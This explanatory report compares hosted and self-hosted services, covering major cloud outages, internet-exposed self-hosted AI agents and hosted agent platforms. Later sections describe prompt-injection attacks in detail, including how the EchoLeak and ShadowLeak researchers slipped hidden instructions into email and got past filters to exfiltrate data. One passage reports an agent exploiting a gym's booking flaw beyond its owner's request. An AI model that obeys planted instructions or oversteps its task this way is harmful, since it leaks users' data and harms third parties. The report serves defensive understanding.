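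AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage on the night of 19 October 2025 to the program that updates DynamoDB's DNS records. One of the program's three copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main address for the Northern Virginia region, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, although it was now in use. This left the address's record empty, and the automation couldn't repair it.

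The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes, and customers could reach the DynamoDB database again by 2:40 a.m. But AWS also uses DynamoDB itself, including in the system that starts new rented machines. That system holds a lease on every physical server, and the leases had been expiring while the database was down. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system, and new machines were starting again by 5:28 a.m.

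Those machines got their network settings late, so automatic health checks failed and took working equipment out of service. The outage ended at 2:20 p.m., after 14 and a half hours. Amazon's own shopping site was among those disrupted, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region* (2025).

Rented machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. If the clinic had kept its mail server on one of them, the server would probably have kept working, while a booking program that stored its data in DynamoDB, where the provider does more of the work, would have failed for almost three hours.

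### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare relays traffic to its customers' websites and screens out unwanted automated visitors. It recognises these visitors using a file of about 60 traits, which it rebuilds every five minutes and sends to every machine in its network.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database that produces a file of traits for its traffic software. The query that built the file began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew past 200 traits, the most the software could accept. The software crashed when it read the file, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages (Cloudflare (2025)).

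Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, went down by coincidence. The outage began at 11:20 UTC. Engineers restored most traffic by 14:30 by sending out an older copy of the file, and everything was working by 17:06. The outage disrupted thousands of sites, including X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025).

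A clinic that ran its own web server behind Cloudflare would also have lost its website, even if the server was working. It might not have been able to turn Cloudflare off, because the customer login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Only customers who were already logged in could reach their settings.

Cloudflare sends the file out quickly so that it can respond to new attacks, much as it sent out filters for the PHP flaws before the flaws were public. This protects every customer quickly, but a faulty change can also break all their sites at once. A host can reduce this risk by trying each change on a small part of its network first, though it will then respond to attackers more slowly. Cloudflare has said it will check its own files as strictly as it checks input from users, and add more ways to switch off a failing feature.

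The Cloudflare failure was the third in a month at a very large host. The second occurred on 29 October, when a software defect let a faulty configuration through Microsoft's safeguards (CRN, *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*).

### A day without Outlook

The most serious outage of 2026 so far was also Microsoft's. Microsoft 365, including Exchange Online, failed at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, and the effects lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the consultancy 365Fanatic's summary of the final report.

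A July update to the gateway servers that pass users' traffic to their mailboxes caused the fault. Under heavy load, the update made processes inside a server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder (Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

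Nothing happened for more than three months. Then, according to Microsoft (2026), North America reached its daily peak while maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the same gateways. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed in turn. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If traffic held steady, each remaining server would have received five times its normal load.

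As at Amazon, recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't work quickly on a months-old defect, so engineers had to write a new update.

During an hours-long Microsoft outage, users in 74 countries and territories reported problems within an hour. A judge in Manchester sent a jury home, and British police asked people to phone in urgent reports because the online forms weren't reaching them (ABC News, *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage*, 2026). New Zealand paused all visa processing. In one Colorado county, relatives had to post bail in person because jail staff weren't receiving the emails that confirm online payments (Bickerton, *Microsoft Outage hits global operations*, 2026). The total number of people affected is unclear, though Microsoft has more than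 450 million paid business subscriptions.

The defect was in a configuration that Exchange Online uses, not in ordinary Windows, so it didn't affect organisations running their own Exchange servers. In the 2021 attacks, those self-hosted servers were vulnerable and Exchange Online wasn't.

### Deleted sites and machines that wouldn't start

Those three hosts restored service within about a day. Atlassian, which makes Confluence and the project tracker Jira, took up to two weeks to restore service after an outage in April 2022. Engineers meant to remove an old add-on but gave a script the identifiers of whole customer sites, and it permanently deleted the sites of 775 customers. Atlassian had backups, but its customers shared databases, and it had no quick way to restore several hundred customers' data without also undoing everyone else's recent work.

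Few of the 775 affected customers could work around the loss, because Atlassian held both the live data and the backups. An organisation that ran Jira itself could have restored a working backup in an afternoon, if it had one. The outage affected well under 1% of Atlassian's customers, which shows that a problem limited to a few customers can still take a long time to fix.

Organisations that run their own machines can also go down together if they let one supplier update all those machines at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software, which detects attacks on customers' own computers. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that couldn't start couldn't receive the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled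 about 7,000 flights over several days.

### Are self-run systems down less often?

In the Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), 50% of data centre operators reported an "impactful" outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 21% a year. About one operator in 20 had a serious or severe outage in those three years, or roughly 1.7% a year.

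Cloudflare's 2025 failure was its first since 2019 to stop most of its core traffic, a rate of one in six years, or about 17% a year. That is ten times the operators' rate for serious outages, but the two figures measure different things. The survey question covered problems specific to data centres, such as lost power. The Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft failures involved no fault in the buildings, so a survey of that kind could have missed all three. The survey's headline figure also combines companies that run data centres for themselves with those that run them for others, and it excludes organisations such as a clinic with a server in a cupboard.

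Press reports are worse evidence than the survey. Of the 122 publicly reported outages that Uptime collected for 2025, 34% were serious or severe, compared with 10% of the worst outages that operators described in the survey. Uptime rates the accuracy of public reports as poor. The public is also much more likely to hear about a host's outage. AWS promises a public summary after any broad outage, while a clinic whose own server fails may tell only its patients.

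At best, we can compare the hosts' known failures with those of a plausible self-hoster. For each failure, the table shows the highest uptime a customer could have had that year if the failure cut them off for its full duration.

| Outage | Length | Best possible uptime that year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's database, October 2025 | 2.9 hours | 99.97% |
| Cloudflare's main failure, November 2025 | 3.2 hours | 99.96% |
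| Amazon, whole event | 14.5 hours | 99.83% |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | 23.8 hours | 99.73% |
| Atlassian, April 2022 | up to 14 days | 96.2% |

Suppose the clinic's own mail server breaks down once every three years and takes three days to replace. It would be down for an average of 24 hours a year, about as long as Exchange Online was down in its worst week of 2026. Microsoft doesn't have a failure like that every year, so a clinic with no technician would probably still have less downtime with hosted email. I wouldn't expect much difference for an organisation with spare hardware and staff on call.

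### The same hours, all at once

Hours of downtime are a poor measure of harm when many organizations go down at once. Suppose a town has ten clinics that each see 50 patients a day and could take five more. If one closes for a day, the other nine can take 45 of its patients, and five go without care. If every clinic closes for one day a year, 50 patients go without care when the closures fall on different days and 500 when they all fall on the same day, though ten clinic-days are lost either way.

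Email is a partial exception. Two organisations can email each other only when both their systems work. If each is down for ten hours at different times, they can't correspond for 20 hours, but if both are down at the same time, they lose only ten. A global outage is also widely known, so courts and customers may forgive a missed deadline. Jeremy Singer, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, told the Associated Press that many office workers felt they were having "a virtual snow day". The police and the courts, however, had work that couldn't wait.

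Published cost estimates don't capture this difference. Haranas cites New Relic's estimate of $1.85 million per hour for a high-impact outage, and Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, cites Splunk's figure of about $900,000 per hour for the world's largest companies. Both firms sell monitoring tools. More importantly, an average per company leaves out harm to the people who rely on those companies, such as a patient who finds every clinic closed.

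### What a backup buys

If two independent services each have 99.9% uptime, both should be down together for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. But if a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, they are down together for about 53 minutes, a hundred times as long. The value of a second service therefore depends mostly on how much of its downtime has the same causes as the first's.

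Shared causes of failure are hard to spot in advance. During Amazon's outage, customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, though the copies lagged behind. But for about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, another AWS database, couldn't run queries in any region because Redshift checked their logins in Northern Virginia. A clinic that planned to use Teams whenever Outlook failed would have had trouble with both in November 2026. Moving Teams traffic to the shared gateways had helped trigger the failure.

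Donnellan and colleagues similarly argue that spreading work over several sites limits the damage when one fails, but that it costs more and that keeping the sites synchronised can introduce faults that nobody notices.

Cheap precautions may help a small organisation more. The clinic could print the next day's appointments and phone numbers each evening and export its bookings every week. That wouldn't restore its email, but the doctors could still see their patients. The printout would be confidential, so staff would have to shred it.

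Workarounds improvised during an outage can lead to a breach. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services. A company that routed its visitors around Cloudflare got its website back without Cloudflare's filters, and might have forgotten to restore them.

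### Rules for critical providers

One customer can't make Microsoft test its updates on bigger servers, so some governments have introduced regulations. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major technology incidents, keep a register of their suppliers, test their recovery plans and prepare a way to leave any provider that supports an important function.

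The act also puts critical providers under direct oversight. European supervisors published the first list on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. It named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare. An overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a company withholds information, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

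The recommendations aren't binding, but if a provider refuses to follow them, national authorities can eventually order financial firms to stop using the service. That threat is hard to carry out when so many firms would have no alternative. Microsoft had been on the list for almost a year when its gateways failed, though a single outage can't show whether oversight works. The rules directly protect only the financial sector, but clinics also benefit if the provider repairs a system they share with banks.

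### When the model is down

Outages also stop self-hosted agents that use a hosted model. Two of the ten entries in Haranas's list for 2026 concern AI models: a series of outages of Anthropic's Claude in August and a failure of Google's Gemini. Microsoft's November outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic.

An agent stops working when any service it needs is down, so the downtimes add up. Suppose the clinic's own machine and its chat app each have 99.9% uptime, the model service 99.5% and the hosted mailbox 99.7%. These figures are invented, but the mailbox figure is close to Microsoft's ceiling for 2026. Multiplying them gives the agent 99.0% uptime, or about 87 hours of downtime a year. The clinic's own machine accounts for only about nine of those hours, so moving the agent program to a host would hardly change the total.

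A second model helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. In the sample OpenClaw configuration described earlier, only the local model would still work if all of Anthropic's service went down. To use it, the clinic would need a powerful enough computer, which would sit idle on most days, and would have to accept any mistakes the weaker model made with its bookings.

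## What goes wrong with AI agents that people host themselves?

If the clinic ran its booking agent on its own computer, a failure at the model provider would stop the agent for a few hours, but an intruder who took over the agent could do far more damage. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the gateway, the central program of the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw, runs on the owner's machine and passes messages from chat apps to a model. The agent can then run other programs on that machine.

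*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what a self-hosted agent needs access to: keys for the model provider, logins for the user's accounts, local files and add-ons written by strangers. An agent hosted at the clinic might hold the mail password, the bookings and the payroll login, whereas the clinic's old mail server held only mail.

### How a private assistant ends up in public

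OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security-rating company Bitsight, that owners who want to reach their assistant from anywhere rent a cheap server and set the gateway to accept outside connections. The control page then does not work over an unencrypted connection, so many owners switch off the check that blocks it, or put a relay in front of the gateway that makes every visitor appear to connect from the same machine.

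OpenClaw asks for a password or token, but Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a". Before the project was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, owners could run it with no login. The University of Hong Kong ITS alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* mentions more than 900 such copies.

Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own machine, has no built-in login. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the official version for Docker, a system for packaging software, also accepts connections from other machines if the owner follows the standard instructions.

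Researchers count these programs by scanning the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Cruz and the security-rating company SecurityScorecard all looked for OpenClaw's control page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's results, and CyberDesserts (2026) reported a later count in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* and Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, counted Ollama servers. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* and Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, counted tool servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, to offer an agent functions such as searching a database.

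| Software | Counted by | Period | Reachable from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Censys | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 |
| OpenClaw | Cruz | 27 January to 8 February 2026 | More than 30,000 in total |
| OpenClaw | SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February 2026 | 40,214 |
| OpenClaw | CyberDesserts | 31 March 2026 | 63,070 |
| Ollama | SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 in total |
| Ollama | Xu and colleagues | Year to 13 February 2026 | 152,137 in total, 16,059 on the last day |
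| MCP servers | Goldberg | 2025 | 1,862 |
| MCP servers | Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 |

### What "exposed" proves

The largest numbers in the table are totals over many months. Xu and colleagues scanned every day and found about 13,000 Ollama servers on an average day, less than a tenth of the year's total. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer. The total also counts addresses rather than owners, so someone who rebuilt a rented server every week could appear dozens of times. But about 10% of the addresses were reachable on at least 90 days, and these probably matter most to an attacker looking for a machine to use.

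The OpenClaw counts are hard to compare. CyberDesserts says exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February, yet its figure for the end of March is higher than all three earlier counts. Either the number kept climbing after 9 February or the counts used different methods.

Censys found that most of the OpenClaw copies it could reach still required a token. In contrast, it reported that every tool server it counted lacked a login, and Goldberg reported the same for 119 servers checked by hand. But Censys identified tool servers by getting them to list their tools, and it notes that a server with a proper login would not have answered. Its figure therefore can't show what fraction of all tool servers lack a login. A missing login also isn't always a mistake, since hundreds of these servers offer things like news and weather.

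Some of the others look more dangerous. Censys classified 687 as offering control of a system, and about 90 had a tool with a name like "run_command". Censys didn't try any of the tools, because that would have meant using strangers' machines. It warns that a tool may be a dummy or need a further password. One server that seemed to hold a company's production secrets was most likely a decoy.

Decoys may distort the Ollama counts too. The most common version over the year was 0.1.33, the last before the fix for a flaw that let attackers run their own code on the server. The most common model was only 271 megabytes. Both would suit a researcher's decoy, but a forgotten experiment would look the same. Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as servers that people set up and then left alone.

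SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of Ollama hosts offered "tool calling", which it considers the most serious risk. This label shows that a model on the server can generate requests to use tools, but not that the owner has connected any, so the share of servers that could act on the outside world is probably much lower.

### Who comes knocking

Anyone who leaves such a server open should expect requests from strangers. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days in the summer of 2026, two on a rented cloud and two at a university. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, an average of about 870 a day for each decoy, although a few addresses sent most of the requests.

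About 79% of the requests were only for information, such as which models the server had. Another 19% contained a prompt, usually something trivial like a multiplication, probably to check that the model worked. The remaining 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models. These included 55 attempts to reach files such as cloud credentials and private keys, as well as attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software. In 27 requests, the sender tried to plant a note asking for a Bitcoin donation.

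Many of the visitors were probably researchers, since companies such as Censys scan the same ports. The attacks were all only attempts, because the decoys had no model and nothing to steal. These attempts show that attackers are looking for such servers, but not how often an attack on a real one would succeed.

Attackers also look for agents on machines that have none. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks on the internet, reviewed two weeks of logs from one small web server and found that someone had been systematically searching it for MCP servers, AI assistants' configuration files and model servers, though it had none of them.

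### Flaws and how quickly owners fix them

Techzine reports that 12,812 of the OpenClaw copies SecurityScorecard counted, about 32%, were open to complete takeover. Three serious flaws had public attack code. One let an attacker take control of an agent if its owner clicked on a malicious link.

*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, an independent check of the program's code, found that OpenClaw had fixed all three flaws before SecurityScorecard published its count. But 78% of the copies still carried one of the project's two earlier names, so those versions dated from before the end of January. That was a delay of at most a couple of weeks, which isn't slow compared with the 43-day median in Verizon's data. Some of these copies were also recent installations, since Cruz saw people still setting up versions under an abandoned name.

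The same check tested 59 security claims by outsiders and found that none of them worked against the version that was current at the time. That result only covers owners who keep their software up to date. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, 150 of them in the last twelve days of February. The largest groups concerned the gateway's connections and the channels through which messages arrive. The total partly reflects how many researchers were looking, and one update can fix dozens of flaws at once. Still, at the average rate for the whole period, an owner who ignored updates for a month would miss fixes for nearly 200 flaws.

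Flaws don't always lead to attacks. One flaw in OpenClaw sometimes let people connect to its gateway without proving who they were, which could give them full control. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no attacks using it when it assessed the flaw on 9 March, a month after the fix, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), though there may have been attacks CISA hadn't heard of.

Xu and colleagues measured updating more directly. For each of five flaws in Ollama, they listed the addresses running an affected version and checked them again on the last day of their study. Between 0.4% and 2.9% had updated, depending on the flaw, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. For a flaw that could leak login tokens, the share of servers on an affected version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software, rather than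 through updates.

This method misses owners who replace an old server with an updated one at a new address, so the true update rate is probably higher. The sample is also skewed toward less careful owners, because the most careful ones are unlikely to leave a model server open to the internet. Even so, these results are far worse than those for the WordPress flaws of July 2026, which four in five affected sites had fixed within five weeks.

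Owners can also get a weak security setting from a reputable supplier. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), which summarises an article in Dark Reading, Nvidia's NemoClaw, a tool for setting up OpenClaw agents, set Ollama to accept connections from outside the machine. As a result, a malicious web page could add lasting hidden instructions to the agent's model. By late August, Nvidia had fixed this for Mac and Linux but not for Windows.

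### Add-ons from strangers

OpenClaw's owners can extend it with "skills", small packages of code and written instructions that people share on a marketplace called ClawHub. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that anyone with a GitHub account can upload one. The second most downloaded skill lets agents search the marketplace and install more skills by themselves, so the clinic's agent could run code that nobody at the clinic chose.

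Criminals have used malicious skills to spread Atomic macOS Stealer, an infostealer like the ones behind the Snowflake thefts, according to research by the security company Trend Micro cited in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026). DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* reports hundreds of malicious skills, but it is less clear how many people installed them.

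Skills that aren't malicious can also be risky, because they collect powerful permissions. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* examined 1,937 skills and found that 336 (17%) asked for access to Google Workspace and 170 (9%) for access to Microsoft 365. A skill that sorts email needs to read it, but Cyera, a data security company, says the agent then reuses these permissions without asking its owner to approve each action. According to the independent code check, OpenClaw asks for confirmation by default before it runs a tool. The two claims may be about different things, since approving a command on the owner's machine isn't the same as approving every request to a connected mailbox.

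ClawHub is a central service, so people who host their own agents still share one point of failure. A malicious skill can reach thousands of separate machines, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. The damage would probably spread more slowly, because each owner or agent has to choose to install the skill.

### Agents the employer doesn't know about

Suppose the clinic decides not to use an agent, but its receptionist installs OpenClaw on her work laptop and connects it to her mailbox. The agent uses her login, so its activity looks much like hers to the mail service. Nobody else at the clinic will check whether the agent is up to date or which skills it has.

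Employers can look for signs of such agents on computers they manage. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes how the company's product watches for programs that OpenClaw starts and for computers that look up the address openclaw.ai. This works only where the employer has installed the product, so the clinic would probably miss an agent that the receptionist ran at home or on a server she rented for $5 a month.

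Scans from outside also can't reliably show whose data an agent can reach. Cruz matched exposed copies of OpenClaw to the organisations that owned their addresses and found some in healthcare, finance and government. Most belonged to the technology sector, which includes companies that rent out servers. A hospital employee's agent on a rented server would therefore count as technology, so the number of agents with access to hospital data could be much higher than Cruz's results suggest.

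### Looking for victims

Much of the alarm about self-hosted agents comes from researchers' tests. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 test attacks on QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, succeeded. Attempts to obtain credentials worked 86% of the time. These tests show what an attacker could do after reaching the agent, but they harmed nobody.

There is also evidence of real harm, but it is weaker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies of OpenClaw, about 1.4% of the total, to earlier breach activity. That link comes from the company's records about those addresses, so the activity may have had nothing to do with the agent. On a rented server, it may have involved a previous customer.

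DataDome, which sells protection against unwanted automated traffic, says criminals have hijacked OpenClaw servers to copy data from travel and shopping sites, take over accounts and commit payment fraud. DataDome matched the fingerprints of OpenClaw servers with traffic to its customers. That is good evidence that the servers sent the traffic, but weaker evidence that criminals had hijacked them, because people can also use their own agents to copy prices. HUMAN Security, a company in the same business, found cases where it couldn't tell legitimate use from abuse.

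HUMAN Security also mentions researchers who found infostealers taking OpenClaw's settings, including the keys to other services. This requires an infected computer but not an exposed gateway. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a protected store for secrets but left them unencrypted on the disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

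According to the blog HackingPassion, attackers resell access to other people's model servers at half price. The owner would lose computing time and electricity, but not necessarily any data. The blog is not the strongest source, since it also says Ollama's default settings expose the server, which isn't true of an ordinary installation.

In at least one incident, the agent itself did the damage. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026), summarising an article in CSO, describes an OpenClaw agent that used a flaw in a gym's booking system to manipulate the appointment queue after its owner asked it to make a booking. The clinic could be responsible for such an incident or be harmed by one.

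There seems to be no public count of people or organisations harmed through self-hosted agents. Snowflake could search its own records for customers at risk, but nobody holds the records of every OpenClaw owner, and an owner whose keys had been copied might notice only an odd bill. The lack of a count is therefore only weak evidence that harm is rare.

### What a careful owner gains

A careful owner can avoid most of these problems, and self-hosting has security advantages. An intruder at Drift got the tokens of hundreds of companies at once, whereas an attacker would have to break into the clinic's own machine to get its passwords. The patients' messages can also stay in the building, but only if the clinic runs the model there too.

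The clinic could run the agent on a separate computer, as many OpenClaw users seem to have done. An intruder would then find none of the clinic's other files there, though the agent's accounts would still be at risk. Giving the agent a separate mailbox that receives only booking requests would limit the damage if its email account were compromised.

The owner can also read all the logs on the agent's machine at no extra charge, but someone has to look at them. Microsoft's email customers had to pay extra for logs in 2023.

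Owners can get security warnings from the software and still easily ignore them. In one small test, a tester ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a local model and found that the agent could read, change and delete files outside the folder it was supposed to work in. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's security audit had warned before the test that the sandbox (a barrier between the agent and the rest of the machine) was off. Version 2.0 also came with its new sandbox switched off.

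It is hard to tell how many owners take such precautions, because the scans don't detect them. Xu and colleagues point out that their count leaves out servers behind a firewall or a proper login. The 40,214 copies of OpenClaw that SecurityScorecard counted in February would be a tenth of the total if there were 400,000 copies, but only 1% if there were four million. The project had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May, but that doesn't give the number of copies, since people can star a project without running it and many owners never star it.

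Careful owners often use a hosted service for the riskiest part of running an agent, which is connecting to it from outside. Cruz considers a VPN such as Tailscale the safest option, and Censys says many operators reportedly use Cloudflare's tunnels. Tailscale and Cloudflare run central services that arrange these connections. With either one, the clinic would still host its own agent and keep its own passwords, but it would depend on another company to keep strangers away from the gateway.

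## What goes wrong on hosted agent platforms?

The clinic could also hand the whole agent, with its passwords and keys, to a hosted agent platform. The clinic would then have no gateway to expose and no OpenClaw updates to install. But the agent would still read email from strangers, and anyone who tricked it could misuse whatever access it had.

### What the host takes over

AWS and Anthropic both sell such platforms. AWS's AgentCore Runtime gives each user session its own small virtual machine, with separate memory and files. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, code in one session can't reach another customer's work, and AWS shuts the machine down and wipes its memory when the session ends. An attacker who took over the clinic's agent during one patient's booking should therefore lose control of it afterwards, unless the agent keeps files between sessions.

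AWS also patches the operating system, and customers can log who called the agent and which commands it received. A rule that denies access overrides every rule that allows it, so an administrator can block new requests with a single rule, though this may not stop work already under way.

Anthropic's platform, Claude Managed Agents, came out of a problem with an earlier design, which ran code written by the company's model, Claude, in the same workspace as the credentials. Anthropic explains that an attacker only needed a prompt injection that could get Claude to read its own environment to obtain the credentials. Limiting what each credential could do would have helped, but Anthropic chose to put them out of reach.

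According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the program that controls the agent now runs apart from the workspace and keeps an append-only log of each session. Customers store keys in a vault and list the web domains each key can reach. The workspace holds only a placeholder for each key (Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*). OpenClaw 2.0, by contrast, left its stored secrets unencrypted on the owner's disk.

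The vault prevents theft of a key but not all misuse of it. An attacker who controlled the clinic's agent couldn't copy the mailbox key for later use, but could still tell the agent to read the mailbox.

Customers can also run part of the agent themselves. VentureBeat describes an arrangement in which Anthropic runs the agent's main loop while the agent's tools run on the customer's systems. The clinic could then keep its files in the building, except for any text the model needed to read.

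### What the customer keeps

AWS leaves the customer responsible for the agent's code, permissions and network settings, and for preventing prompt injection. The customer must also track which session belongs to which user, because AWS doesn't enforce this. If the clinic's booking page mixed up two session numbers, one patient could end up in another's conversation even though AWS had kept the virtual machines isolated from each other.

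If the clinic uploads the agent as plain code, AWS updates the programming language as well as the operating system, until support for that language version ends. If the clinic packages the agent with its own software, it has to rebuild the package to get fixes.

Some default settings favour convenience over security. AWS's set-up tool creates broad permissions that AWS calls unsuitable for production. Any code in the virtual machine can also request the credentials of the agent's role, much as it could on an ordinary rented AWS server. A similar arrangement on such a server made the Capital One theft easier.

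By default, agents on Anthropic's platform can connect to any site on the internet. This makes a hijacked agent much more dangerous, because it can send what it reads anywhere. Pluto Security tested the network controls and found that they worked well but protect only customers who configure them. It called limiting network access the most effective change a customer can make. Snowflake had also offered protections that customers could leave off.

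### Why an email can give orders

A model's input combines its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched into one stretch of text, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts attacks that exploit this with older attacks on databases, which programmers can prevent by checking that input has the right structure. Ordinary language has no fixed structure to check, and an order to an agent can look just like a request to a colleague.

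Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, lists three conditions that together let prompt injection leak data: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. The clinic's booking agent would meet all three even on a hosted platform, because it reads the mailbox, strangers write to the mailbox, and it has to reply to patients.

Hosts filter incoming text for planted instructions, but an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious emails, and each attempt is independent. If an attacker sends 300 differently worded emails, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An attacker who subscribes to the same service can also test wording privately, and wording that works there will probably work on other customers.

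### Two leaks from hosted assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a user's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security reported a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let an outsider steal some of that data by sending the user an email, even if the user never opened it. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the malicious email along with other material and followed the instructions in it. Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image, and the user's device sent them out when it tried to load the image.

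Microsoft had three defences against this: a filter for planted instructions, a filter for links and a block on unfamiliar sites. The researchers got around all three. They got past the block by sending the request through Microsoft's own Teams service, so an employer monitoring its network would probably have seen only traffic to Microsoft.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a working AI product. Researchers produced the leak as a demonstration, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May, and customers didn't have to do anything.

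ChatGPT's Deep Research agent reads sources and writes reports, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email with instructions hidden in tiny or white text could make the agent collect an employee's name and address from other messages and send them to an outsider. The user only had to ask the agent to research their recent mail.

In this case, the agent opened the outsider's web address from OpenAI's machines. The data never passed through the clinic's network filters or the security software on its laptops, so neither could detect it. If the clinic had run the agent on its own computer, it could at least have blocked or logged connections to unknown sites, though few small clinics would have done so.

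Radware, a security company, reported that the final version of the email succeeded in 100% of repeated tests. The agent refused the first, direct requests, and the versions in between worked only some of the time. The tests show that a patient attacker could get through OpenAI's safeguards, but not that most malicious emails would.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, about seven weeks later. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. As with EchoLeak, one fix protected every customer. Until then, every customer who had connected a mailbox was exposed, with no patch to install and no public warning. These delays aren't comparable with the 43-day median patch lag for self-hosters, because they start when a researcher reports the flaw, while the patch lag starts when a fix is released.

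### The fault keeps coming back

Researchers have gone on finding similar leaks in hosted assistants. The table shows what each attack needed from the victim.

| Flaw | Assistant | What the victim had to do | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Ask for research on their email | August 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link | By mid-June 2026 |
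| RovoBlast | Atlassian Rovo | Open a link | By 10 August 2026 |
| A second link flaw | Microsoft Copilot, personal and business | Open a link | August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Make an ordinary request | September and November 2026 |

SearchLeak, a flaw found by the security company Varonis, could expose emails, calendar entries and files through a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious sites were unlikely to flag it (The Next Web). *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (OECD, 2026) reports that the August flaw in Copilot, also found by Varonis, worked through a link too. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that let one crafted link make Atlassian's assistant send out company data.

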